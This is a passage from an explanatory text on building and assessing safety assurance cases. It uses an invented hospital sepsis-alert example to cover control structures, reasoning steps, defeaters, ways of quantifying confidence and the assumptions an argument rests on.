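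The hospital sets the target at 80% of sepsis patients. If doctors then treat 95% of those patients in time, 76% of all sepsis patients receive timely treatment (0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76), just above the 75% in the hospital's top claim. The three-hour limit for antibiotics leaves the doctors at least two hours.

**Claim 1: Staff assess at least 80% of patients who develop sepsis within an hour of onset.**

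- Context: the adult wards from January to June, version 4.2 of the model, the December threshold, and the control structure as the hospital reviewed it in December.
- Reasoning step: the claim holds if staff already reach 80%, if the hospital has dealt with the ways in which each controller could lower that share, and if the controllers' actions fit together.
- Assumption: doctors who review the notes afterwards can date the onset accurately enough.

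The claim rests on eleven subclaims:

- 1.1: Staff reach 80% at this threshold before January.
- 1.2: Nurses examine patients promptly after an alert.
- 1.3: The safety committee acts when alerts become too frequent.
- 1.4: The vendor doesn't install a model that is worse for this hospital's patients.
- 1.5: The regulator warns the hospital of faults that other hospitals have reported.
- 1.6: Every necessary responsibility has an owner.
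- 1.7: Controllers don't issue conflicting commands.
- 1.8: Feedback reaches each controller in time.
- 1.9: Each controller's process model matches reality closely enough.
- 1.10: Two independent teams and a review of past incidents found no cause that the argument leaves out.
- 1.11: The requirements in this argument don't create or worsen another hazard.

Claims 1.2 to 1.5 follow the train door pattern. The table gives one unsafe control action for each controller, though a full case would need many more.

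| Claim | Unsafe control action | Causal factor | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Nurse | Does not examine the patient within 20 minutes of a true alert | Recent alerts were false, and the nurse believes this one is too | Each alert shows the readings behind it, and one that nobody opens within ten minutes goes to the nurse in charge | Times from alert to examination, with true alerts listed separately, and unannounced test alerts |
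| 1.3 Safety committee | Leaves the threshold alone after alerts rise above 50 per 1,000 patients | It meets every three months and sees old figures | The chair receives a weekly count and must respond to a breach within three days | An audit that compares the dates of counts, decisions and changes to the threshold |
| 1.4 Vendor | Installs an update that misses more sepsis after surgery | It tested the update on records with few surgical patients | The update first runs on the hospital's own records, and the hospital approves the results for surgical patients separately | The test report, and an installation log that matches every version to an approval |
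| 1.5 Regulator | Does not warn the hospital after others report missed cases | The reports omit the model version, so they look unrelated | Every report names the version, and the regulator compares the reports weekly | A sample of old reports, traced from filing to warning |

Suppose that, in a four-week trial in December, staff assess 29 of 33 sepsis patients (88%) within the hour. This is only modest support for claim 1.1, because a ward whose true rate was exactly 80% would do at least that well about 18% of the time. Even a much longer trial would cover only the conditions in which it took place. The other claims give reasons to expect the result to last when staff change or the number of alerts rises.

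Like the top claim, claim 1 lapses when the threshold or model changes. If the committee changes the threshold under claim 1.3, or the hospital approves a model update under claim 1.4, the hospital has to repeat the trial and review the rest of the argument. It may prefer to save small changes for the end of June, but it shouldn't delay an urgent change to keep its assurance case valid.

The hospital can write the vendor's requirement into a contract, but it can't impose a requirement on the regulator, which has authority over the hospital. If the regulator won't supply the sample of old reports, claim 1.5 has no evidence and the hospital should mark it as an assumption. The hospital can reduce its reliance on that assumption by agreeing with other hospitals to exchange reports of missed cases directly.

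The ward also has a conflict like the one between the train door requirements. Sending unanswered alerts to the nurse in charge may speed up sepsis assessments, but it can take that nurse away from a patient with chest pain. To support claim 1.11, the hospital could compare waiting times for other urgent patients before and after it introduces the rule.

### Responsibilities without a gap

All four controllers could meet their own requirements and patients could still wait too long. Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, writes that when decision-makers depend on one another, safety results partly from coordination, and that existing methods give limited guidance on analysing it. Claims 1.6 to 1.9 in the hospital's argument cover coordination, and no single actor can make them true or supply all the evidence for them.

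Suppose nurses change shifts at 19:30 and the tool raises an alert at 19:28. The alert goes to the day nurse, who is getting ready to leave. The night nurse's phone starts receiving alerts at 19:30, so it never shows this one. Both nurses have followed their instructions. After ten minutes the alert goes to the nurse in charge, but that role changes hands at the same time, so the alert may reach another phone that nobody is carrying.

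The hospital can look for such gaps by tracing every requirement to a named post. Leveson and Thomas do this for an engineering company and find that contractors receive minimal supervision on quality and safety. In another of their examples, four controllers at the same level are supposed to coordinate projects, but none is responsible for doing so. Leveson and Thomas also want a model of an organisation to specify who has authority and who is accountable. Such a model of the hospital would show whether the clinical safety officer has any power over the rota.

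Giving a job to several people doesn't necessarily close a gap. Leveson and Thomas point out that parallel controllers can respond faster, for example when any of several operators may stop a dangerous operation, but that each controller may assume another is acting. If two nurses receive the same alert, each may leave it to the other. The hospital could make the first nurse who accepts an alert responsible for it and show that nurse's name on the other nurse's phone.

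An audit is the natural evidence for the written part of claim 1.6. The auditor checks that each requirement has a post, each post has a holder, and each holder has a deputy and enough authority. Drills test whether the arrangement works. The hospital could send a test alert for an imaginary patient at 19:28, or report a simulated serious fault in the model on a day when the clinical safety officer is on leave. Drills should be unannounced, because staff who expect a test alert will be watching their phones for it. They should also be brief, so that nobody neglects a real patient.

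### Commands that conflict

Suppose the safety committee requires phones to sound for every sepsis alert. The ward manager, after several drug errors, orders nurses to silence their phones while they give out medicines. Each order reduces a danger, but a nurse on a medication round can't follow both.

The hospital can search for such conflicts by comparing control actions in pairs. The seven actions in its control structure make 21 pairs, few enough to go through in a meeting. For each pair, the participants ask whether both actions can affect the same person or device, and who decides if the actions conflict. The list of actions has to include standing orders such as the one about silent phones, which may appear in the structure only as part of a broader action.

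Written orders are not enough evidence for claim 1.7, because people often settle conflicts without telling anyone. Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow in a control structure shows only that a controller can send a command, and that the person who receives it may disregard it, sometimes for good reasons. If nurses silence their phones because they are obeying someone else, the records will show slow responses at eight in the morning and eight in the evening, but not the reason for them.

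Watching people work can reveal the reason. Simonsen and Berby describe a Norwegian programme for certifying drones, in which observation of missions with several drones revealed poor communication, unclear roles, and mismatched intentions between the operators and the autonomous systems. On the ward, an observer following a medication round would see a nurse silence the phone and could ask why. People may behave differently when watched, so the hospital should repeat the observations, include nights, and make clear that it won't punish anyone for what the observer sees.

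### Feedback in time and accurate process models

Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake control unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must know when the aircraft is skidding, and measurements of wheel speed can provide this information. The hospital can do the same for its controllers and add a limit on how old the information may be:

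| Controller's responsibility | What the controller must know | Feedback | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse: examine patients who may have sepsis | Whose condition has changed | Alert with the latest readings | 45 minutes on opening |
| Safety committee: keep alerts manageable | How many alerts there are and how long they wait | Count and waiting times | One week |
| Vendor: keep the model accurate | Which cases the tool misses on real wards | Doctors' reviews of patients' notes | One month |
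| Regulator: warn hospitals of faults | Whether several hospitals have the same problem | Incident reports with the model version | One week |

The hospital can test the one-hour limit for the nurse by adding up the delays. Suppose staff take readings every 30 minutes and enter them within five. The alert arrives within one minute, and the nurse opens it within nine minutes and examines the patient within another ten. In the worst case, a patient whose sepsis begins just after a reading waits 30 + 5 + 1 + 9 + 10 = 55 minutes, five minutes less than the limit, if the next reading triggers an alert.

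If staff took readings every four hours instead, the same patient could wait almost four and a half hours, even if the tool, the phones and the nurse all met their own limits. The department that runs the server might report excellent delivery times, and the ward might report that nurses open alerts promptly, but neither report would include the wait for the next reading.

The best evidence for claim 1.8 is therefore a set of response-time records that follow individual patients from onset to examination. The hospital must combine data from several systems, and should first check that their clocks agree. A server clock that runs five minutes fast would make the records show no margin, and a slow one could hide a real delay. Averages are poor evidence here because an average of 40 minutes could include a large group of patients who wait two hours every night.

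Feedback can arrive on time without anyone reading or believing it, so claim 1.9 needs separate evidence. One method is to ask controllers what they believe and compare their answers with records from the same week. For example, the committee might say that nurses open night-time alerts within ten minutes, but the log might show that they take 25. An interviewer could also ask nurses what it means when the tool raises no alert. If some answer that the patient doesn't have sepsis, their process model is wrong, because the tool misses some cases.

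Drills can test beliefs that people find hard to describe. In a simulation, a doctor might see a surgical patient with a fever and no alert, and the trainers could record whether the doctor considers sepsis. Training certificates are weaker evidence. SCSC calls evidence about a process indirect when the claim concerns the product of that process. A certificate shows that a nurse attended a course, but on a busy night six months later the nurse may not believe what the course taught.

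Several kinds of evidence can also share a weakness. Suppose the response-time records and the drill results both treat a nurse opening an alert as the response. They may agree perfectly, but neither shows that anyone went to the patient's bed. SCSC advises reviewers to consider whether pieces of evidence are independent, and to check that each one exists and supports the claim. For this claim, having an observer time nurses' arrivals at the bedside on two or three night shifts could add more than another thousand phone records.

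No single department produces all this evidence, so somebody has to collect it. The clinical safety officer could organise the work, but claims 1.6 to 1.9 also need an owner who can change the rota, settle a dispute between the committee and the ward manager, and enforce the vendor's contract. In most hospitals that would have to be a senior executive.

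## Testing the reasoning steps and the confidence they support

Checking the evidence for each of the hospital's eleven subclaims does not show whether together they establish claim 1, that staff assess at least 80% of sepsis patients within an hour of onset. To test the step from the subclaims to claim 1, an assessor supposes that all eleven are true and looks for a way claim 1 could still be false.

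If there is no such way, the subclaims guarantee the claim, and the step is deductive. In an inductive step, the subclaims support the claim without guaranteeing it. The hospital's step is inductive. Its claim 1.10, for instance, is only that two teams and a review of past incidents *found* no cause missing from the argument. This claim could be true even if a cause nobody found delays every fourth assessment.

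The hospital can make the step deductive by adding a subclaim that nothing outside the other subclaims will bring the share below 80%, with the two teams' search as evidence for it. This doesn't make Claim 1 more certain, because the new subclaim may be false, but it gives an assessor a written statement to challenge. The statement has to be specific enough for evidence to count against it. Otherwise an author could make any bad step deductive by adding "if the other subclaims are true, so is the claim".

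Opinions differ on how far authors should insist on deductive steps. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, treats assurance cases as inductive arguments and notes that there is no generally agreed way to assess such arguments. Authors can strengthen an inductive step with what Rushby calls confidence claims. For example, under DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, reviewers check that the software's requirements contain everything in the system's requirements and nothing extraneous. They also check that the software's requirements are verifiable. The second check gives more reason to believe that the reviewers could do the first one properly, though it doesn't close a logical gap.

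*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) called for steps to be deductive wherever possible, with special attention to any remaining gap. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) goes further, arguing that if subclaims merely suggest a claim, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing. This seems right for overlooked causes, but it is less helpful for claims about the future. To get from a trial in December to a claim about June, the hospital has to add a subclaim that the coming months will resemble December. All its evidence for that subclaim comes from the past, so the argument still depends on an inductive step.

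### Five building blocks

*Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) analyses the structure of real cases and derives five basic blocks, which are standard reasoning steps for CAE. Each block normally has a side-claim, which states the condition under which the step works. A side-claim is logically another subclaim, but case writers draw it to one side because it concerns the reasoning.

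| Block | What it does | Example from the ward | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Staff reach 80% by day and by night, so they reach 80% overall | Every patient counts in exactly one of the two groups |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another | The tool catches 90% of cases in the vendor's records, so it catches 90% on the ward | The records resemble the ward's patients in every way that affects detection |
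| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | Staff respond promptly to sepsis, because they assess at least 80% of cases within an hour | This is an adequate meaning of "promptly" |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | 80% assessed × 95% of those treated in time = 76% | The 95% applies to the patients whom staff assess within the hour |
| Evidence incorporation | Turns a record into a claim | The December records show prompt assessment of 29 patients out of 33 | The records are genuine and complete |

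These steps usually go wrong in their side-claims. The hospital's first estimate, that 81% of sepsis patients would receive timely treatment, was a calculation without a valid side-claim, because it combined a detection rate with a response rate from a much quieter ward. A decomposition fails when its parts leave something out. In Rushby's example, an author argues that part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two, and so must assume there are no other modes. An author who divides the ward's work between day nurses and night nurses needs a similar assumption, which may be false for the alert that arrives at 19:28, just before the shift change.

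Evidence usually enters the argument through two blocks. The first supports a claim about what somebody measured, and the second, a substitution, turns it into a claim that is useful to the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 around the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, even though they had fewer holes, because aircraft with heavy engine damage had not returned and so were missing from the figures. The ward's alert log has a similar gap, because it does not record the patients whom the tool missed.

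The useful claim also needs evidence that would look different if the claim were false. Suppose the hospital wants to show that nurses examine patients promptly after an alert, and starts out 50% confident that they do. The phone log has a 90% chance of looking good if they do and a 60% chance if they don't, because nurses may open an alert just to silence it. A good log therefore raises the hospital's confidence only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. An observer on the ward is harder to mislead, so a good report from one might have a 90% chance if the claim is true and only a 10% chance if it is false. That report would raise confidence from 50% to 90%.

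The ratio of the two chances is 1.5 for the log and 9 for the observer. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio to weigh evidence in wartime codebreaking, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it, or similar measures, for assurance cases. They don't insist on numbers. Asking how likely it is that the log would look the same if nurses were ignoring patients is often enough to show that the evidence is weak.

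### The two side-claims that carry an emergent property

An engineer who adds up the weights of an aircraft's parts needs only the side-claim that the list of parts is complete, which anyone can check against the aircraft. A claim about timely treatment requires much more of its side-claims. If the author decomposes it over hazards, or over the ways each controller could cause one, that list must also be complete, but there is no finished object to check it against. The subclaims must also cover interactions, since a hazard that is under control by itself can get out of control when another occurs. Bloomfield and Rushby write that an argument decomposed over hazards must consider them all, "both individually and in combination".

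Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that two hazards need three subclaims: one for each hazard alone and one for both together. They may need a fourth, for a hazard that recurs while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence. The ward's three hazards form seven combinations, and ten hazards would form 1,023. Nobody can write a separate argument for each, so the assurance case has to show that most combinations are harmless or cover them with a single subclaim about "everything else". The argument may then depend more on that subclaim than on all the others combined.

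To support a claim that a list of hazards is complete, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This evidence is weak for a ward because analysts' lists differ so much. Even the hospital's two teams together probably missed a few unsafe control actions, so the claim that the list is complete is probably false. The hospital needs a narrower side-claim, that nothing missing from the list would bring the share below 80%. Records of late assessments can help support this claim. If reviewers trace 40 late assessments and find a listed cause for every one, any unlisted cause is probably rare, at least under the conditions in which those delays occurred.

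### Assurance claim points

A full defence of these two side-claims could be longer than the rest of the argument. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, propose moving such material into a separate confidence argument. The safety argument gives the reasons the system is safe, and the confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument's structure and evidence.

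Assurance claim points connect the two. In a GSN diagram, the author puts a small black square on a link and attaches a confidence argument to the square. The link may be an inference from subclaims to a claim, or a reference to context or evidence. The hospital could put one square on the step from the eleven subclaims to claim 1, with an argument about the two teams, their methods and what they may have missed. Another could go on the link to the control structure, with an argument that the December review included the night staff.

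Hawkins and colleagues expect the separation to make both arguments clearer and to keep out superfluous evidence. But someone who reads only the safety argument may never learn that its list of hazards is doubtful. In Assurance 2.0, by contrast, a claim visibly loses its support when a side-claim beneath it fails. For the hospital, it seems better to keep completeness and interactions in the main argument as side-claims, and to use claim points for lesser matters such as the accuracy of the server's clock.

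### Defeaters and counter-cases

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in favour of what one already believes. Anyone using it to build an assurance case has to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Claim 1 would be rebutted if 40 of the next 60 sepsis patients waited more than an hour. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false. Discovering that someone had invented the December records would undercut claim 1.

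Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out what happens after somebody attaches a defeater to the diagram:

- Until somebody investigates it, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top.
- If the investigation sustains the defeater, the author has to change the argument and perhaps the system.
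- If the investigation refutes it, the argument stands, and the defeater stays in the file for later readers with the same worry.
- If the defeater is sound but the risk is insignificant, the author may accept it as a residual doubt.

Even a sustained defeater usually makes a claim unsupported and not false, because a claim can be true although one argument for it fails.

People who share an author's assumptions may find few defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* therefore suggests a counter-case, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim, which a different team could write. The counter-case needs only one strong defeater to succeed. However, a completely independent team may raise objections that have little to do with the original argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that practitioners often struggle to search systematically for defeaters,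 and classifies examples from the published literature to help them. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) has less confidence in new notations and tools, and proposes a process in which authors look for ways the system may be unsafe.

The search can stop when the case is "indefeasible", which means its authors are confident that no doubt remains that would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote this criterion mainly for systems such as flight controls and nuclear protection. They say justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has of a hospital ward. A hospital can aim for indefeasibility, but it will probably have to stop when several determined searches in a row have found nothing serious. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise concludes that Bloomfield and Rushby's categories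 of residual doubt may be incomplete for advanced AI, and adds a category called contextual doubt, which covers outside conditions the developer can't control.

### A defeater for the hospital's argument

In this invented example, a nurse reads the hospital's argument and notices that every subclaim assumes the patient is on the ward. Patients leave for scans and minor procedures, sometimes for two hours. Nobody records their vital signs while they are away, so the tool receives no new data. The nurse attaches a defeater to the side-claim that nothing outside the other subclaims will bring the share below 80%: "The argument omits patients who are away from the ward when sepsis begins."

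This is an undercutting defeater, because it exposes a missing case but doesn't establish that staff miss their target. The side-claim, claim 1 and the hospital's top claim all become unsupported while the safety officer investigates. The officer finds that the December trial counted only patients on the ward. In the previous six months, 30 of 200 sepsis patients were elsewhere at onset, and staff assessed only six of them within the hour. If staff assess 88% of the other 170, as in the trial, that is about 150 patients, which brings the total to 156 of 200, or 78%. Since 78% is below the target, the defeater is now also a rebutting one.

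The manager of the scanning department objects that staff record some examinations on paper. This is a second-level defeater, an objection to the evidence for the first defeater. The safety officer checks the paper notes and finds two more prompt assessments, which brings the total to 158, or 79%. The objection was correct, but two more assessments are too few to refute the first defeater.

The hospital could lower the target for claim 1 to 79%, since 0.79 × 0.95 still gives just over 75% of patients treated in time. The argument would then hold, but with almost no margin, and the change wouldn't help any patients. The hospital instead decides to send a portable monitor with each patient and to direct alerts to a nurse in the scanning department. Staff would then need to assess ten of the 30 patients promptly, two more than before, for the total to reach 80%. Thirty such patients take about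 six months to arrive, so the first evidence must come from drills.

The argument gains a subclaim about patients who are away, and somebody has to look for defeaters to that too. For example, a portable monitor may run out of battery, or the scanning nurse may be unable to leave a patient in the scanner.

Suppose the records had instead shown that only one of the 200 patients was away at onset. Even if staff always missed such patients, the total would fall by half a percentage point, and the hospital could accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor doubts can accumulate, so ten may be acceptable but not 100. Sixteen doubts of half a point each would lower December's 88% to the 80% target.

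*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording each defeater's rationale, assumptions and severity, especially when a reviewer dismisses it. The hospital's card would include the assumption that few patients leave the ward. If a new scanner doubled the number of scans, anyone reading the card would know to reconsider the defeater.

### Adding up the doubts

Small doubts about individual premises can add up to a large doubt about the claim they support. Let the doubt about a premise be the probability that it is false. If an argument has *n* premises with doubts *d*₁ to *dₙ*, then:

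P(all premises are true) ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*)

The chance that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of each premise's chance of being false, no matter how the premises depend on one another. The two are equal if no two premises can be false together. If some can, the sum counts those cases more than once and is too high.

With twenty premises and a doubt of 0.01 about each, the chance that all are true is at least 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. If the premises are independent, it is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The two results are close because two of these premises would rarely be false together by chance.

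If the hospital adds the side-claim about completeness, with a doubt of 0.1, the bound falls to 0.70. The exact figure would be about 0.74 if all 21 premises were independent, and it can't be higher than 0.90 because the side-claim has a 10% chance of being false. Halving the doubt about completeness would raise the bound by 0.05, as much as removing all doubt from five of the other premises. More evidence about the phones would therefore help less than another search for missing causes.

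If the steps are deductive, 0.70 is also a lower bound on confidence in claim 1. The claim may be true even if one of the premises is false, so its chance of being false may be less than 30%. The hospital can estimate what the remaining doubt could mean for patients. Suppose it expects staff to assess 12% of sepsis patients late if the argument is sound, and 40% if it isn't. At a confidence of 0.70, the expected share of late assessments is 0.70 × 12% + 0.30 × 40% = 20.4%, just over the permitted 20%. At 0.80, it would be 17.6%.

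If the hospital deleted the side-claim about completeness from its argument, the calculated bound would rise from 0.70 back to 0.80, although the argument would be worse. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that removing part of an argument raises the result, and answer that the step above the removed part would then no longer be deductive. That flaw doesn't show up in the arithmetic, so someone has to check the logic before adding up the doubts.

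Some authors count defeaters instead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure called Baconian probability, under which an author who has resolved eight out of ten defeaters reports 8|10. The notation records progress, but not how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. An author could also improve the score by adding and resolving ten trivial defeaters.

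### The NASA review of confidence calculations

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in an assurance case. In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which represent uncertain statements and the conditional probabilities that link them. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted between true and false. One used a weighted average.

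In their review, Graydon and Holloway looked for evidence that each technique gives trustworthy results, then tried to find a case in which it doesn't. They reproduced the examples its creators gave where they could, then altered them, keeping the structures and weights similar so that nobody could easily accuse them of misusing the technique.

They found such cases for nine of the twelve. Two of the remaining papers had no worked example they could replicate, and the example in the third was unsuitable. In one example they altered, the argument covered 21 hazards and the calculated support for safety was 0.801. When they replaced the good evidence about one hazard with mostly unfavourable evidence, the figure fell only to 0.765, and the argument was still acceptable under the technique. When they then treated 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the figure fell to 0.079,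 although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

Another example concerns completeness, the side-claim that matters most for the ward. One technique gave about 89.5% confidence in a system's safety when confidence in the completeness of the hazard analysis was 85%. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. The technique still rated the system as probably safe when there was almost no confidence that the hazard analysis was complete.

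The evidence for the techniques was thin. Only two of the twelve had been assessed empirically. In one assessment, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and their judgements differed from the technique's results by roughly one category on a five-point scale. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to calibrate the technique, so the agreement may not carry over to other arguments. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, but the survey didn't measure accuracy.

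The altered examples show that the techniques can fail, but not how often, and some of the inputs were deliberately extreme. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might be accurate enough in most cases, but they argue that its proponents must demonstrate this before anyone relies on it to decide whether a critical system may operate. They also doubt that some techniques are practical for a full-sized case. One requires at least 51 GSN elements for every item of evidence, so a case with only 20 items would need more than 1,000.

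### What defenders of quantification reply

Bloomfield and Rushby give the most direct reply in their 2025 report. They note that words, like numbers, can mislead decision-makers, citing the different ways people interpreted "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also concede that managers relied on unjustified risk figures before the Challenger disaster, despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather.

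Their main answer to the altered examples is to separate two jobs. Assessors should first decide whether the argument is sound, and calculate confidence only if it is. An argument with strong evidence against one of its 21 subclaims would fail the first check, so no average could hide the problem. They also multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim. With 90% confidence in the subclaims, this gives much more plausible results for the completeness example:

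| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Safety, by the technique Graydon and Holloway tested | Safety, by Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

The 2025 report also replaces Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier recommendation to add up doubts or multiply confidences throughout a case. Both methods use the same calculation regardless of why an argument has several subclaims, and they give very low confidence for a large case. Bloomfield and Rushby now use a different formula for each kind of relationship. If two independent methods support the same claim, the assessor multiplies their doubts, so doubts of 5% and 10% leave a doubt of 0.5%. If the subclaims cover separate hazards, the assessor takes an average weighted by risk. If each subclaim depends on the one before it, as when an alert must arrive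 before a nurse can respond, the assessor multiplies conditional confidences.

The choice of formula greatly affects the overall confidence. For three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 55%, while treating the subclaims as independent support for the same claim gives 99.7%. An assessor who wanted a high figure could defend the second formula by exaggerating how independent the evidence is. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to make an argument seem rigorous. For the ward, the sum of doubts remains the safer check on the whole argument, because a busy night can undermine several subclaims at once.

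The weighted average can still hide a weak point that passes the first check. If an assessor is 99% confident about 19 equally important hazards and 60% confident about another, the average is 97%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the individual figures would reveal the 60% and prompt an investigation. This is a good reason to write the figures down, but it means the useful result is the list of figures, not the average. They themselves write that the absolute values have little significance, and that the calculation is for comparing arguments and finding where to spend effort.

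They support the new method with derivations and worked examples, not with the trials Graydon and Holloway had asked for. Those trials would test whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. The hospital could easily run the first test by asking five assessors to estimate the doubts in its argument separately. If their totals ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, the hospital would have no good reason to treat its own 0.70 as a measurement.

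## Context and assumptions, before and during use

The hospital has 0.70 confidence in Claim 1, that staff assess at least 80% of sepsis patients within an hour of onset. The claim covers the adult wards from January to June, with version 4.2 of the model and the December threshold. These conditions are the claim's context. If they hold, the evidence and reasoning support the claim.

Suppose a technician restores an old settings file in February, which lowers the threshold. Every reasoning step is as valid as before and the December records are still genuine, but they describe the ward as it was before the change. Claim 1 could still be true, because the nurses might cope with the extra alerts, but the hospital no longer has support for it. A reviewer who checks the argument line by line will find nothing wrong, so somebody also has to compare the argument with the ward as it is now.

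### Definitions, surroundings and behaviour

Some context only defines terms, and although a definition can't be false, people can apply it inconsistently. If one doctor dates the onset of sepsis from the first abnormal reading and another dates it from when the patient looked ill, the second doctor's patients will seem to have been assessed more quickly, even though nobody reached them any sooner.

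Other context describes the system's surroundings, and that description can be wrong or go out of date. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, gives examples from TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that commercial aircraft fly at no more than 600 knots, so TCAS has to handle two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed that air traffic might reach a certain density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years, which gives a date for checking the assumption.

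Assumptions about behaviour are the most fragile, because people adapt. TCAS lets pilots turn off its instructions to climb or descend, so that these don't distract them during take-off. The designers assumed that pilots would use this option only then, or on the final approach to parallel runways. The option is a safety feature, but it created a new assumption, so somebody has to monitor how pilots use it.

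One short statement can involve all three kinds. The invented hospital argument assumes that each adult ward has at least four nurses at work throughout the night. This statement needs a definition of "nurses at work", because it is unclear whether a nurse on a break or a student counts. It depends on a description of the surroundings, namely that each ward has 24 patients. It also assumes that managers will find a replacement when a nurse calls in sick.

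The number of nurses matters because the argument relies on them taking a set of readings from every patient every 30 minutes. Suppose each set takes two minutes, so a round of 24 patients takes 48 minutes of nursing time, and other work that can't wait takes another 60 minutes of nursing time every half hour. Four nurses have 120 minutes available in each half hour and need 108. Three nurses have only 90, which leaves 30 for readings, so a round takes them 48 minutes to complete. The longest wait from onset to examination then rises from 55 minutes to 73, which is over the one-hour limit.

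If nobody can guarantee an assumption, it becomes a limit on how people may use the system. Adler and Klaes describe an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. No other component can ensure that the heat gets through a worker's clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. Similarly, a hospital that can't guarantee four nurses every night could claim prompt assessment only for the nights when it has four.

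### Work as written and work as done

Procedures describe the work as their writers imagine it, so reading them is not enough to establish the context. In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) studied how an English intensive care unit gives drugs through a drip. The unit has 20 beds and usually one nurse per patient. The unit's nursing, pharmacy and anaesthesia staff met safety specialists in roughly monthly workshops over about nine months. They also walked through the process twice and mapped it as 38 functions using FRAM, Hollnagel's method for tracing how everyday work varies.

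Ideally, a nurse works from a complete written prescription, but nurses sometimes give a drug before the prescription is written. In an emergency, a doctor may give the order aloud and write it down once the patient is stable. If a continuous infusion is about to run out while the doctors are elsewhere, a nurse may keep it going, expecting someone to renew the order. The staff's own precautions are that two nurses should hear a spoken order for a high-risk drug and that the nurse records the dose in the notes. But the nurse then has the extra job of making sure that the written order follows.

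The second nurse's check also varies. It should happen before the infusion starts, but sometimes happens afterwards or not at all, and the two nurses often do it together, which makes it less independent. One reason is that the rules conflict, because a nurse should not leave a patient but has to do so to check a colleague's infusion.

The study by Furniss and colleagues is good evidence that these practices exist on the unit, but it did not count how often they happen, and the clinicians who described the work were also authors. An assurance case that assumed a written prescription before every infusion, or an independent check of every dose, would still have a false context there. An engineer who believed that staff always followed the procedure might design a pump that will not start without a prescription, and so delay a drug in an emergency.

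The sepsis claim has the same weakness if the hospital takes its treatment times from prescriptions. A patient might receive antibiotics on a spoken order two hours and 40 minutes after onset, with the doctor writing the prescription 40 minutes later. The hospital would then count a timely treatment as late. On another ward, where the doctor writes the prescription first and the drug waits in the pharmacy, it would count a late treatment as timely.

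An analyst can look for such gaps before a rule takes effect. In *Where the rubber meets the road*, Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015) tested whether FRAM could identify instructions in draft intensive care guidelines that conflicted with how people already worked. But staff may not want to describe their shortcuts to a manager. In *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, McMillan (2026) compared a veterinary hospital's written procedures for infusions with anonymous accounts from its staff.

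To check its assumption that four nurses are on the ward at night, the hospital could compare the rota with the ward's door-badge records, then use an anonymous survey to ask the night staff about anything those sources miss. The staff might say that one of the four regularly spends two hours helping in the emergency department. The rota would be correct and the badge records would show that nurse arriving and going home, but the ward would have three nurses for part of most nights.

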